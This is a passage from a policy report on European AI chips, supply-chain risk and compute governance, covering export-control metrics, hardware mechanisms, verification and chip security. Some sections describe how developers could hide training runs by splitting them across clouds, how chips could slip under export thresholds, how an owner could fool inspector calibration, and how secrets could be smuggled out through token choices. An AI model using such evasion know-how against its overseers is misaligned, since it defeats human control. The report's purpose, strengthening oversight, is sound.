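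The server therefore needs two foreign foundries, and losing either would stop production. If each had a 5% chance of stopping in a given year, independently of the other, the chance that at least one would stop would be nearly 10%. The processor is easier to replace than the Europa accelerator. Europa plugs into a standard slot, so after some software work an integrator could use it in a server with an Intel or AMD processor. No other European company sells a ready substitute for Europa, so Samsung is the more important supplier for AI work, although critics usually talk about TSMC.

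### Who could stop supply, and when users would notice

The times below are rough estimates for a complete cutoff without warning.

| Layer | Main supplier | Who could stop it | When users would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a delivered server | The customer | No foreign supplier | Never, apart from breakdowns |
| Software updates | SiPearl and Axelera | A new owner, or bankruptcy | Months later, when a new model or security flaw needs one |
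| Memory | Samsung for Rhea1's HBM | Samsung, Seoul or Washington | Within weeks or months, on new orders |
| Making Europa | Samsung | Samsung, Seoul or Washington | After some months, on new orders |
| Making Rhea1 | TSMC | Taipei, Washington or a Chinese blockade | After some months, on new orders |
| Licensed circuits | Arm and Arteris | London or Washington | After years, in the next generation |
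| Design software | Siemens, Ansys and others | Washington, or the suppliers | After years, in the next generation |

Washington appears in most rows because American rules can cover chips that foreign factories make with American equipment or software. In 2020 it used this power to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. In a presentation at a European Space Agency event, Axelera AI (2026) told buyers that its small accelerators carried "no ITAR risk", meaning that American arms-export rules don't apply to them. That matters to a defence ministry that wants to resell a drone containing one, but it doesn't protect buyers from the ordinary export controls that Washington used against Huawei.

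An American order against European chip companies still seems unlikely, and neither South Korea nor Taiwan has an obvious reason to cut off Europe. Both need machines from the Dutch company ASML to make advanced chips. Some suppliers have also invested in European chip companies. Arm invested in SiPearl (EIB, 2023), and Samsung's venture fund invested in Axelera (University of Bristol, *Axelera AI raises $68 million Series B funding*). A more ordinary danger is that foundries and memory makers serve small customers last during a shortage. European buyers would then wait longer and pay more, even if no government had acted against them.

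### Is the sovereignty an illusion?

The Estonian commentator Kristjan Port thinks Europe's claim to chip sovereignty is largely illusory. Daily Baltic's *Europe’s chip sovereignty claim rests on illusions* (2026) summarises his argument, which concerns Rhea1 and appeared two months before the server. He argues that Europe still depends on TSMC's factory in Taiwan and is unlikely to expand its own chipmaking capacity much soon. Rhea1 will equip part of Jupiter, Europe's fastest supercomputer, but Jupiter gets most of its performance from 24,000 Nvidia chips, while Elon Musk's data centres in Memphis could eventually hold nearly 1.44 million.

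The usual reply is that controlling a machine doesn't require controlling the factory. GeekRadar's *SiPearl and Axelera pair European chip designs in an AI inference server* (2026) notes that an organisation can run its own AI service while depending on outside manufacturers. Telecompaper's *SiPearl and Axelera to launch sovereign AI server* reports that the companies promise customers full ownership of their servers. A ministry that had such a server and a stored open-weight model in June 2026 would have kept that model running while Anthropic's customers lost theirs.

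This reply is correct, but a server full of Nvidia chips would also have kept running, and with a much larger model than Europa supports. The fair way to judge a European design is therefore by what it adds to a stock of American machines.

It adds something in two cases. The first is if Washington revived its January 2025 plan to cap exports of American accelerators. The caps wouldn't automatically cover a Dutch chip made in a Korean factory, and extending them to a European company's product would be a bigger political step. The second is if a foundry became unavailable for a long time. SiPearl and Axelera own their designs, so they could adapt them for another factory, while Nvidia's customers would have to wait for Nvidia to adapt its chips. The work would probably take more than a year, and Europe has few alternative factories. Intel's advanced factory in Ireland is American-owned, and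 the plant that TMSC is building with European partners in Dresden will make only older kinds of chip, at 12 nanometres and above. A chip redesigned for Dresden would be slower, but Europe could keep making it.

Port is therefore right about supply, while the companies are right about operation. Calling a product "sovereign" is misleading when it covers only operation, particularly if a minister concludes that supply no longer needs attention. Peddie similarly advises buyers to check the supply chain behind the design.

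Buyers can cover some of the remaining risk cheaply. Suppose a government runs 1,000 of these servers and 5% of them fail each year. After five years without replacements, about 770 would still work. If it had bought 250 spares at the start, it could have kept all 1,000 running. It could also require the companies to leave their source code and design files with a trusted third party, which would release them if a company went bankrupt or a new owner ended support. Spares won't help if demand grows quickly. A ministry whose computing needs double each year would have only half of what it needs after one year without new supply.

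## Would more varied hardware weaken oversight through chips?

The supply chain that exposes European servers to decisions in Washington, Taipei and Seoul also lets governments oversee AI. Compute governance means overseeing AI development through the chips and data centres it needs. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a finished model in minutes, but somebody has to make, ship and power a chip. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is also easy to detect, withhold and count, and that it comes from only a few suppliers. But they warn that hardware progress and "decoupling", in which countries build separate supply chains, could weaken this oversight. Decentralised training is already making detection harder. Unusual chips will mainly make counting harder, though probably not for some years.

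### Can governments still see a large training run?

Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need more than nine months for a 10^26 FLOP training run and would draw roughly 14 megawatts, including servers and cooling. Inspectors can look for the electricity use with a meter or for the heat with infrared cameras. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 oversight tools by readiness and finds that coarse power monitoring and cloud companies' billing records already work. Classifiers can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from power use, network traffic and chip activity, but that result assumes a cooperative data centre. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against a developer trying to hide its training.

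Other digital accelerators hardly affect detection, because a large cluster of TPUs is about as conspicuous as one of GPUs. An optical or analog system that did the same work with a tenth of the energy would be harder to detect, because the run would need only 1.4 megawatts, about as much as a hospital. The classifiers, which were trained on data from conventional machines, might also miss it. But nobody is close to saving that much energy across a whole training system. Efficient model designs make the run itself smaller, as with Marin's 792 GPUs.

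Decentralised training is the most serious problem. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed only eight GPUs, which use about 15 kilowatts including their server, far too little for a satellite to detect. A developer could also split a run deliberately to avoid detection, which Ansari compares to "structuring", where criminals split a large bank deposit into many small ones to avoid a reporting rule. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. By a RAND calculation that Ansari cites, a developer could in theory have hidden the run as 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP. If the jobs ran on different companies' clouds, each company would see a modest customer unless the companies pooled their records. Network traffic might not reveal such a run either, since INTELLECT-1's sites exchanged updates only every 38 minutes.

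Some official definitions would not cover such runs. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on clusters that exceeded 10^20 operations a second and had links of over 100 gigabits a second. Google's test of decentralised training joined four regions at 2 to 5 gigabits a second, so the order would have treated each region as a separate cluster. A newer American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to close this gap for foreign customers. It limits how much computing a data centre can supply to companies based in China and certain other countries, and it counts the combined computing of "linked data centers" towards that limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified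 whole. It is unclear whether this covers twenty unrelated participants who exchange updates every 20 minutes.

An open network has to advertise for participants, so regulators can find out about it, but there may be nobody they can order to stop it. A secret run needs many sites that trust one another, which probably limits it to states and large organisations. For now, the runs that are hardest to detect are also too small for most laws to cover. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. A network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could reach twice that threshold in 100 days, and then poor detection would matter a lot.

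### Can suppliers still refuse to sell?

Export controls work only if the seller is within a government's reach. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium come from American companies, so they add little difficulty for Washington. Huawei is already outside American control. Analog and photonic chips could put more suppliers out of reach, because many more factories can make their main components than can make a GPU. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen plants that could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. Efficient model designs and decentralised training get more out of chips that customers already own, and customs checks can't stop the ideas behind them from spreading.

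Strict controls can also encourage the alternatives. Ansari describes a game-theoretic study by Yoon and colleagues, which found that very strict rules speed up a rival's own innovation, while lax ones allow steady evasion. China fits the finding about strict rules because the controls gave Huawei customers, but they still limit how many chips Huawei can make.

The US government has also begun to apply its controls at the factory. A January 2025 rule presumes that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless the factory or packaging firm can rebut this, for example because the government has approved the designer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, gave designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the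 November rule, left fewer ways to avoid the presumption for designers based in countries where buyers need a licence for such chips. This approach suits unusual hardware quite well because it starts from how a chip is made rather than what it computes. It could also cover a photonic start-up that needs an advanced digital control chip.

### How the rules count

A training-compute threshold is the number of FLOP used in training above which a law places duties on a model's developer. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP. Ansari points out that regulators have relied on developers' own figures and have had no independent technical way to check them.

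Efficient designs can keep capable models below the EU threshold. Marin's 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP corresponds to 23 billion active weights and about 20 trillion tokens, at six FLOP per active weight per token. If the model had used all 535 billion weights for every token, training on the same number of tokens would have taken about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. Developers can also train a large model privately and use it to train a smaller one, enlarge a model after training, or get better answers by using more compute for inference. Hooker, who described the hardware lottery, has called hard-coded thresholds shortsighted for such reasons.

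American export controls count the speed of a chip instead of the size of a training run. As CSET explains, the measure, called total processing performance, multiplies the chip's maximum speed in trillions of operations a second by the length of the numbers in bits:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The calculation counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from scoring higher just because it works with shorter numbers. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones, and scores about 16,000 either way. Axelera's Europa scores 629 × 8 = 5,032.

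| Chip | Trillions of operations a second | Bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | about 2,000 | 8 | about 16,000 |
| Axelera Europa | 629 | 8 | 5,032 |
| Lightmatter's photonic processor, if counted like a digital chip | 65.5 | 16 | 1,048 |

Europa scores about 5% above the main limit of 4,800. That limit dates from the rewritten control in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and Morrison Foerster's summary of the November 2026 changes mentions no new figure. Axelera could slow the chip to 599 trillion operations a second, which would lower its score to 4,792. But a second test covers data-centre chips that score at least 1,600 and at least 5.92 per square millimetre. The slower Europa would need an area of more than 800 square millimetres, about the size of an H100, to stay below the second threshold. Since American rules can apply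 to foreign-made chips, Axelera might need the US government's permission to sell Europa in China.

The score is a poor guide to what Europa can do. Europa scores almost a third as high as the H200 but reads its memory at only a twenty-fourth of the speed, so it writes text much more slowly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) partly recognised this problem in January 2026, when it began to consider sales to China and Macau case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and read their DRAM at less than 6,500 GB/s. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* describes the two limits as a proxy for how useful a chip is in advanced training. The second limit is still based on a conventional design. A chip that keeps all its weights in SRAM, as Groq's does, has no DRAM bandwidth to count, although a rack of such chips reads its memory far faster than a rack of GPUs.

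A warning sign for foundries has a similar gap. The guidance told foundries to investigate designs with both high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. CSET objected that general-purpose processors with AI circuits rarely use such memory, and Europa doesn't use it either.

The November rule uses the same score for whole data centres. Its limit for companies from embargoed countries is 12 million, equal to about 750 H100s or 2,385 Europas. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 750 H100s could do 10^25 FLOP in about 13 months. Axelera sells Europas only to run models, so the rule overstates what some alternative chips can contribute to training.

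### Chips with no obvious count

An analog grid does all its multiplications at once with electric currents, so it has no separate operations to count. Regulators could instead count the digital operations needed to get the same answer. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells that produces a result a million times a second replaces 2 trillion operations a second, so a chip with 300 such grids replaces 600 trillion. But regulators would also have to choose a bit length. The converters might handle 8-bit numbers while noise leaves only about four bits of useful precision. The chip scores 4,800 at eight bits, which meets the limit, but only 2,400 at four.

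The first version of the American control, from October 2022, solved this by explicitly covering analog circuits and multiplying their operations by eight, whatever their real precision. The 2023 rewrite replaced that text with simpler wording about "digital processing units". An exporter could now argue that an analog or optical grid isn't one, although the digital circuits on the same chip would still count. The change has done little harm so far because no such chip can train a large model, but restoring the old wording would be an easy precaution.

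Spiking chips raise a different problem because the number of operations they perform depends on the input. On an ordinary chip, a model with 370 million weights needs about 740 million operations per token. Intel's Loihi 2 skips the 35% of weights that are zero and mostly adds the others, so it does at most about 240 million additions, and fewer when neurons are inactive. The EU threshold counts floating-point operations, and hardly any of these additions qualify. California's law counts "integer or floating-point operations", so it would include them. The American export score is based on multiplications followed by additions, so it doesn't clearly apply.

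For training thresholds, the best substitute is probably to calculate the number of operations from the model's active weights and training tokens, whatever chip is used. The estimate of six operations per active weight per token is the same for a GPU, an analog grid or a spiking chip, and developers know how many weights and tokens they used. The formula would no longer apply if a new chip trained models without the usual backward pass. Regulators can't observe the number of tokens from outside, so they would need records or inspections.

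Export officials need a measure they can apply before anyone buys the chip. They could time how fast the chip runs a few standard models, which captures memory limits but lets designers tune the chip to the test. They could also count the bandwidth of every kind of memory, including SRAM and analog cells, or the area of silicon made in an advanced factory. A combination would be harder to game than any one of these but slower to apply.

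Governments have changed how they measure computing performance before. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) criticised an older American formula because it did not distinguish between architectures and arguably understated the performance of one type of supercomputer. The new formula gave different kinds of processor different weights. Officials had been hearing proposals since 1999, including a simple count of processors and a formula that included memory and network speed, but every option raised problems of definition. A similar seven-year process would be too slow for AI chips.

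### Mechanisms inside the chip

Counting chips at the border doesn't show what happens to them afterwards. A hardware-enabled mechanism, which is a function built into a chip or its firmware, could report, prove or limit how the owner uses the chip.

Location checks are the closest to being used. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Using several servers can narrow down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from September 2026, describes the cost of location checks as feasible but "non-trivial". It recommends location checks backed by physical inspections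 and says they should produce leads on smugglers, but it also identifies significant shortcomings that it argues policymakers have neglected.

Usage reports would give a count of the chip's operations. The H100 already has counters for operations and memory traffic, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and the owner can access them through the firmware. Leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a tamper-resistant counter, by an estimate Ansari cites, and it would take another four years to spread widely enough. If the work began now, such counters would become common between 2032 and 2034.

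A licensed chip works fully only while it holds a valid digital permit, which a regulator renews. One proposal would cut a chip to 1% of its speed when the permit expires. Another would scatter 10,000 small locks across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Together the locks would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of those in an H100. Ansari thinks this allowance looks tight once designers add protection against physical attacks.

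Any of these mechanisms has to be on most chips to work. If only 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 had lacked the mechanism, that would have been 855,000 H100-equivalents, more than SpaceXAI had. Existing chips matter less over time. If every new chip carried the mechanism and the world's stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the older chips would make up less than 1% of it after four years. New chips without the mechanism are a more lasting problem, because their makers can increase production along with everyone else. A government that wanted to evade a licence would buy from a supplier that left the mechanism out, and more varied hardware means more suppliers to persuade to include it.

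### What the law requires

By 9 December 2026 the United States had not enacted a requirement for such mechanisms, but Congress was close to doing so. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to carry some means of verifying whether smugglers have diverted them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a committee version from March that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, which could be met through software, firmware, hardware or physical inspection. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than surprise inspections, so a smuggler would have time to move the evidence.

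The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia representatives told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that the company could track its chips. Foster says they never put this in writing.

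Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Five days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. Bloomberg reported that the House version includes the Chip Security Act and that Congress could pass it within days (relayed in AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026). China had objected in July, calling the proposed curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

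If the bill passes, it would require checks on where chips are, but not usage reports or licences to run large jobs. As introduced in May 2025, it covered only chips in existing export-control categories. An analog or optical processor outside those categories would need no location check, so the problem of counting also affects these mechanisms.

### Why oversight might survive

Most alternatives come from the same factories. TSMC makes Google's TPU, Taalas's first chip and SiPearl's Rhea1, while Samsung makes Europa. An inspector at those two companies could record nearly every advanced chip made outside China, whatever its design. High-bandwidth memory, which TPUs and Trainium need as much as GPUs do, comes almost entirely from three firms. A registry based on wafers and memory would therefore still work with a much wider range of chip designers. It would miss China's SMIC and the older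 factories that can make analog components, but those can't yet supply chips for frontier training at the scale of Nvidia's customers.

Many of the alternative chips are built for inference, and some are easier to govern than a GPU. A Taalas chip can run one model and can't train another. If a country's independent supply consisted of such chips, its government would have a secure AI service but not the means to train a frontier model. Inference chips can still contribute to training, because reinforcement learning needs many machines that only run the model, and developers use model outputs to train other models. But a rule that treats all chips alike would ignore the useful distinction between chips that can train models and chips that can only run them.

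New designs could include the mechanisms from the start. A start-up still drawing its circuits can add a protected counter much more cheaply than Nvidia can add one to millions of installed GPUs. Governments have influence here because they are the first customers for several of these companies. A start-up might still fear that customers will avoid a chip that reports on them, particularly those who wanted independence from foreign control. That concern would weaken if a buyer's own government, or a group of governments, held the keys.

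Control of the keys is also the main political problem with the present system. Ansari expects importing countries to resist remote shut-off because a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, would hold that power. Their resistance is easy to understand after the United States cut off its allies' access to two models in June 2026. Some proposals would require a majority of participating governments to approve certain actions. A state with its own chip supply might find it easier to join such an agreement as an equal, because it could open its own factories to inspection in return for access to others'.

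This argument is plausible but untested. Independent producers could also refuse to join, and an agreement among five suppliers is harder to reach than one between two. Oversight is easier to impose when production is concentrated, but everyone else then finds it harder to accept as fair. On balance, the shared factories are the stronger reason for optimism because they already exist, though a complete hedge would end the dependence on them.

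### Should governments restrict research on new hardware?

Some researchers would go further and restrict the research itself. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, published a draft international agreement. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require supervision of clusters with more than 16 H100-equivalents. It would also restrict algorithm and hardware research that advances AI towards dangerous levels or makes the agreement harder to verify. These rules would prohibit Marin's latest run, and probably also work on decentralised training and some of the hardware projects that ARIA funds to make large-scale AI a thousand times cheaper.

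The reasoning is sound if one accepts the aim. Sixteen H100s at 40% of their peak speed need about five years to do 10^24 FLOP, so a limit on cluster size helps enforce the limit on training. If a new kind of chip were a thousand times faster for the same money, and the rules didn't count it, a small laboratory could reach the training limit in under two days, and no government could withdraw the chip's design once it was public.

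The objections to a ban are mostly practical. Nobody has drawn a clear line between research on AI hardware and research on telecoms, sensors or ordinary memory, which use many of the same components. A photonics group needs only a few dozen people and equipment that many universities own, so inspectors would find it much harder to detect than a data centre. If China didn't join the ban, the research would continue in the country with the strongest motive to get around conventional chips. A ban would also protect Nvidia and the hyperscalers from competitors, which would add to the concentration of power that Sastry and colleagues list among the risks of compute governance. And it could stop engineers from developing chips with better safeguards.

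Sastry and colleagues suggest excluding small-scale computing from controls, limiting controls to risks that justify acting in advance, and regularly reviewing the list of controlled technologies. By that standard, today's analog and optical prototypes don't justify a ban, since the largest has run a model with only 8 billion weights. But waiting would make oversight harder to add, because chip design takes years and early habits are hard to change. Funders could address some of this now. For example, before Britain buys its first specialised chips in volume, it could require the makers to publish an agreed measure of performance and build in a protected identity and usage counter.

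## Can AI on unusual hardware still be checked and secured?

A usage counter can show how much computing a chip has done, but not whether it ran the model its owner declared or whether someone has tampered with it. Inspectors can rerun a sample of the work or get a signed statement from the chip of what it is running. Both methods work fairly well on Nvidia's GPUs and could work on most digital alternatives, although several competitors haven't finished building support for signed statements. Analog chips are harder to check because noise prevents them from ever giving exactly the same result twice. That noise may also make them harder to fool, but most of the evidence on their security comes from simulations.

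### Checking by rerunning the work

If a company declares that it used its chips to run a certain model for customers, an inspector can pick some of the recorded answers at random, rerun them on a trusted machine and compare the results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes the same check for training. The developer would hand over its code, data and saved copies of the weights, and the inspector would repeat randomly chosen stretches of the run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests doing this in a data centre that all sides trust. If the inspector can confirm enough of the declared work, the developer can argue that it had too few chip-hours left for a secret training run.

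This isn't simple, because computers don't always give the same answer. A chip keeps only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. *Hawkeye* (2026) lists the order of addition and the rounding method among the details that chipmakers often leave unspecified.

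These differences are tiny, but they can change a token, and one changed token can alter everything that follows. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites a comparison of 12 setups in which reasoning models' answers diverged on essentially every problem within about 100 tokens. An inspector who only generated a second answer and compared it with the first would therefore learn very little.

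*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) keeps the two answers from diverging. The inspector feeds the provider's finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and checks which token the copy would have chosen at each position. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the provider and inspector agree on a random seed in advance. Over 98% of tokens then match exactly. The check takes less compute than writing the answer because the trusted copy can process all the tokens at once.

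Within 300 tokens, the method detected that a provider had secretly compressed its model to four bits. Subtler changes were harder to find when the hardware differed. When the researchers counted both Nvidia's A100 and its newer H200 as honest hardware for one mixture-of-experts model, their main test could no longer reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness of the answers. The test became reliable again when the inspector used the same setup as the provider. Cryptographic proofs would remove the need for such comparisons, but by the figures Karvonen and colleagues cite, one system would take about six weeks to prove a single 2,000-token answer.

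### How much noise a check can tolerate

Analog chips add noise and drift to these rounding differences. The following numbers are invented, but they show how the cost of checking grows. Suppose an honest chip disagrees with the inspector's copy on a share p of tokens, and the inspector wants to detect a rise of 2 percentage points. To avoid false alarms, the inspector reacts only if the rise is at least three standard errors, where the standard error is the typical chance variation in the measured rate. The number of tokens needed is

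n = p(1 − p) × (3 ÷ 0.02)²

The inspector needs about 220 tokens if honest chips disagree on 1% of tokens, and about 2,000 if they disagree on 10%. At those sample sizes, a real rise of exactly 2 points would set off the alarm only about half the time, so a careful inspector would take a larger sample. But several thousand tokens are only a few long answers, so random noise alone wouldn't make analog chips impossible to check.

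Drift is a bigger problem. If an honest chip's mismatch rate rises from 10% to 12% between calibration and inspection, the inspector can't distinguish the drift from cheating, and a larger sample makes a false alarm more likely. The inspector would have to recalibrate each chip shortly before testing it. An owner who planned to cheat could then make the chip perform badly during calibration so that the inspector would accept more mismatches later.

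Noise also makes it easier to smuggle secrets out of a data centre, because an insider could hide them in the choice of which tokens differ from the expected ones. If 1% of tokens differ, this method could carry at most about 10 megabytes per billion tokens. If 10% differ, the limit rises to nearly 60 megabytes.

The inspector also needs a suitable machine for the rerun. Nvidia's chips are easy to buy, but a rare national chip may be available only from the country under inspection. Software can reduce this problem for digital chips. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* describes kernels that produce identical bits on different generations of GPU, and programmers could in principle write similar ones for other digital accelerators. No such software can make two analog grids agree exactly. But analog chips are poorly suited to training, so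 inspectors looking for secret training runs would mostly be checking digital machines.

### Signed statements and encrypted processing

Attestation lets a remote customer or inspector check which software a machine has loaded without rerunning its work. When a protected machine starts, its hardware computes a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer or inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. On Nvidia's systems, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases the keys for a protected session only after these checks succeed.

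Confidential computing combines attestation with encrypted processing. The hardware encrypts data in memory with keys that the server's operator never holds, and it detects attempts to alter that data. An owner could then run a model in someone else's data centre without letting the staff there read its weights.

Support for confidential computing varies a lot between accelerators. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* compared the chips used by American frontier developers in early 2026 and found that only Nvidia documented this protection on the accelerator itself. Even Nvidia's H100 left its high-bandwidth memory unencrypted, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), but the next generation, Blackwell, added that encryption.

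| Accelerator | Attestation | Encryption on the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | From the chip | Not for its main memory |
| Nvidia Blackwell | From the chip | Memory and links between GPUs |
| AMD Instinct | Relies on the host processor | No protected area of its own |
| Amazon Trainium | For the server as a whole | None documented in early 2026 |
| Google TPU | Confidential version (TPU 8tx) announced | None documented in early 2026 |
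| Qualcomm AI200 and AI250 | Confidential computing announced | Details not announced |

The gap is closing. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists the TPU 8tx, designed for confidential inference, as "coming soon". Qualcomm (2025) promised confidential computing when it announced its inference racks. Amazon instead uses separate security hardware to keep its own staff out of customers' machines and, according to *Innovating with AWS Confidential Computing*, recently extended attestation to servers with AI accelerators. Researchers have designed a system for Huawei's Ascend chips that would protect a model even if the rest of the server were compromised.

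*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that designers built this kind of protection to stop hostile software, not someone with physical access to the machine. It works better for a ministry that owns its servers and fears remote hackers than for an arms-control inspector, because the owner under suspicion has the chip, a laboratory and plenty of time. Ansari therefore argues for tamper-evident hardware, which shows inspectors that someone has opened it, rather than hardware that nobody can break into.

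The second limit is that attestation is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer. If a state-owned company makes a country's chips and holds the signing keys, it can sign false statements, and foreign inspectors would have to take its word. This is a problem mainly when the government wants to prove to others that it is following an agreement, rather than only to protect itself. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, say that verification tools will have to fit many chip designs and network layouts, which becomes more work with each new supplier.

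Weights are also harder to verify on an analog chip. A digital chip can compute an exact fingerprint of the weights in its memory, but readings from an analog chip's memory cells fluctuate. The chip can therefore attest to the weights it received, but not to the exact weights its cells now hold.

### Misleading inputs

Attackers can make a neural network mistake a cat for a dog by changing the image too slightly for people to notice. In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024), Lammie, Büchel and colleagues tested whether analog noise makes this harder. Three kinds of attack succeeded less often against an image classifier running on a real IBM analog chip than on a digital accelerator or in ordinary software. The noise also lowered the chip's accuracy on normal images by about 4 percentage points.

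The advantage remained when the researchers assumed the attacker had full access to the chip and could measure signals inside it. Images designed to fool one chip were also specific to it, so an attacker couldn't easily reuse them against thousands of others. But Lammie and colleagues expect the protection to shrink as engineers reduce the noise, which is necessary to run language models well.

*On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020), an earlier simulation study, was less encouraging. It found that attackers who could repeatedly query the analog hardware made attacks as strong as those on an ordinary network. In one test, a standard attack that did not account for the analog hardware cut accuracy to 0.60%, while an attack tuned to the wrong kind of analog hardware left it at 43.45%. This suggests that much of the protection came from attackers not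 knowing the hardware, and they would know it better once the chips were widely available. IBM's evidence deserves more weight because it comes from a real chip, but it covers only a small image classifier and a simulated text model with 125 million weights.

There is a similar dispute about how well spiking networks resist attacks. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that a standard attack reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 5.92%. Some other spiking networks seem much more robust, but the tests may be too weak. Attackers usually follow the slope of a network's error to find the most damaging change. A spike either happens or doesn't, so it has no usable slope, and attackers have to use a smooth approximation. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that a poorly chosen approximation weakens the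 attack and makes the network seem safe. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) raises a similar concern for networks trained with brain-inspired rules, though it acknowledges that all-or-nothing spikes may provide some real protection.

An attacker might also target a spiking chip's low energy use, its main selling point. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues, 2026) describes small changes to an input that make more neurons fire, so the system uses more energy and takes longer. A drone with a small battery would be more vulnerable to this than a data centre.

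The best evidence on jailbreaks suggests that unusual chips make models less resistant to them, since simulated analog noise made an unadapted Phi-3-mini refuse fewer harmful prompts. None of the evidence above shows that such chips help models resist jailbreaks.

### Reading out the weights

Confidential computing relies on separating memory from computation, and in-memory computing combines them. A conventional chip can keep the weights encrypted in memory and decrypt them only when it needs them, as RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains. An analog in-memory chip multiplies in the same cells that store the weights, so those cells must hold the weights unencrypted. Many types of cell also keep their contents without power, so a thief could take the chip away and examine it.

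Designers can scramble the stored weights instead. Sorrentino and colleagues report an attack that defeated 90% of 176 such schemes within 1,000 seconds, and 98% within about a day.

Attackers may not need to open the chip, because its power use changes with the work it does. In *Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022) used simulated power readings to work out the types, order and sizes of a network's layers, but not its weights. Another simulation, in the survey by Sorrentino and colleagues, assumed that someone had hidden a malicious circuit, called a hardware Trojan, in an analog chip. The Trojan took up less than 0.5% of the chip's area, switched off selected converters and let the attacker recover over 90% of the weights from the power readings. Noise and drift make such a circuit harder to find because testers expect somewhat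 irregular results.

Digital accelerators also leak information. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes attacks on a commercial digital chip that use its power consumption and radio emissions. In another experiment, attackers used real measurements from a prototype of an Nvidia accelerator design to recover the neural network's structure with an error rate below 1%. Sorrentino and colleagues consider the evidence for this kind of leakage strongest on digital prototypes, while most attacks on analog chips exist only in simulation. It is therefore too early to say whether analog or digital chips leak more.

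Protection can greatly increase a circuit's area and energy use. In a simulation of a digital in-memory chip, the broad family that includes Axelera's Europa, one defence added 44% to the circuit's area and 90% to its energy use. A stronger one added 214% and 356%. Such increases could cancel out the energy savings that were the reason to buy the chip. However, one defence for a newer type of memory added only 0.2% to the energy used.

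How much a government should care about a leaky chip depends on the model. If its fallback is an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, a thief gains nothing by stealing the weights, but the government would still want to protect citizens' data and any secret material used to adapt the model. A leaky chip is a much more serious problem for a company whose unpublished weights are worth billions of dollars.

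### Are home-made and open designs easier to trust?

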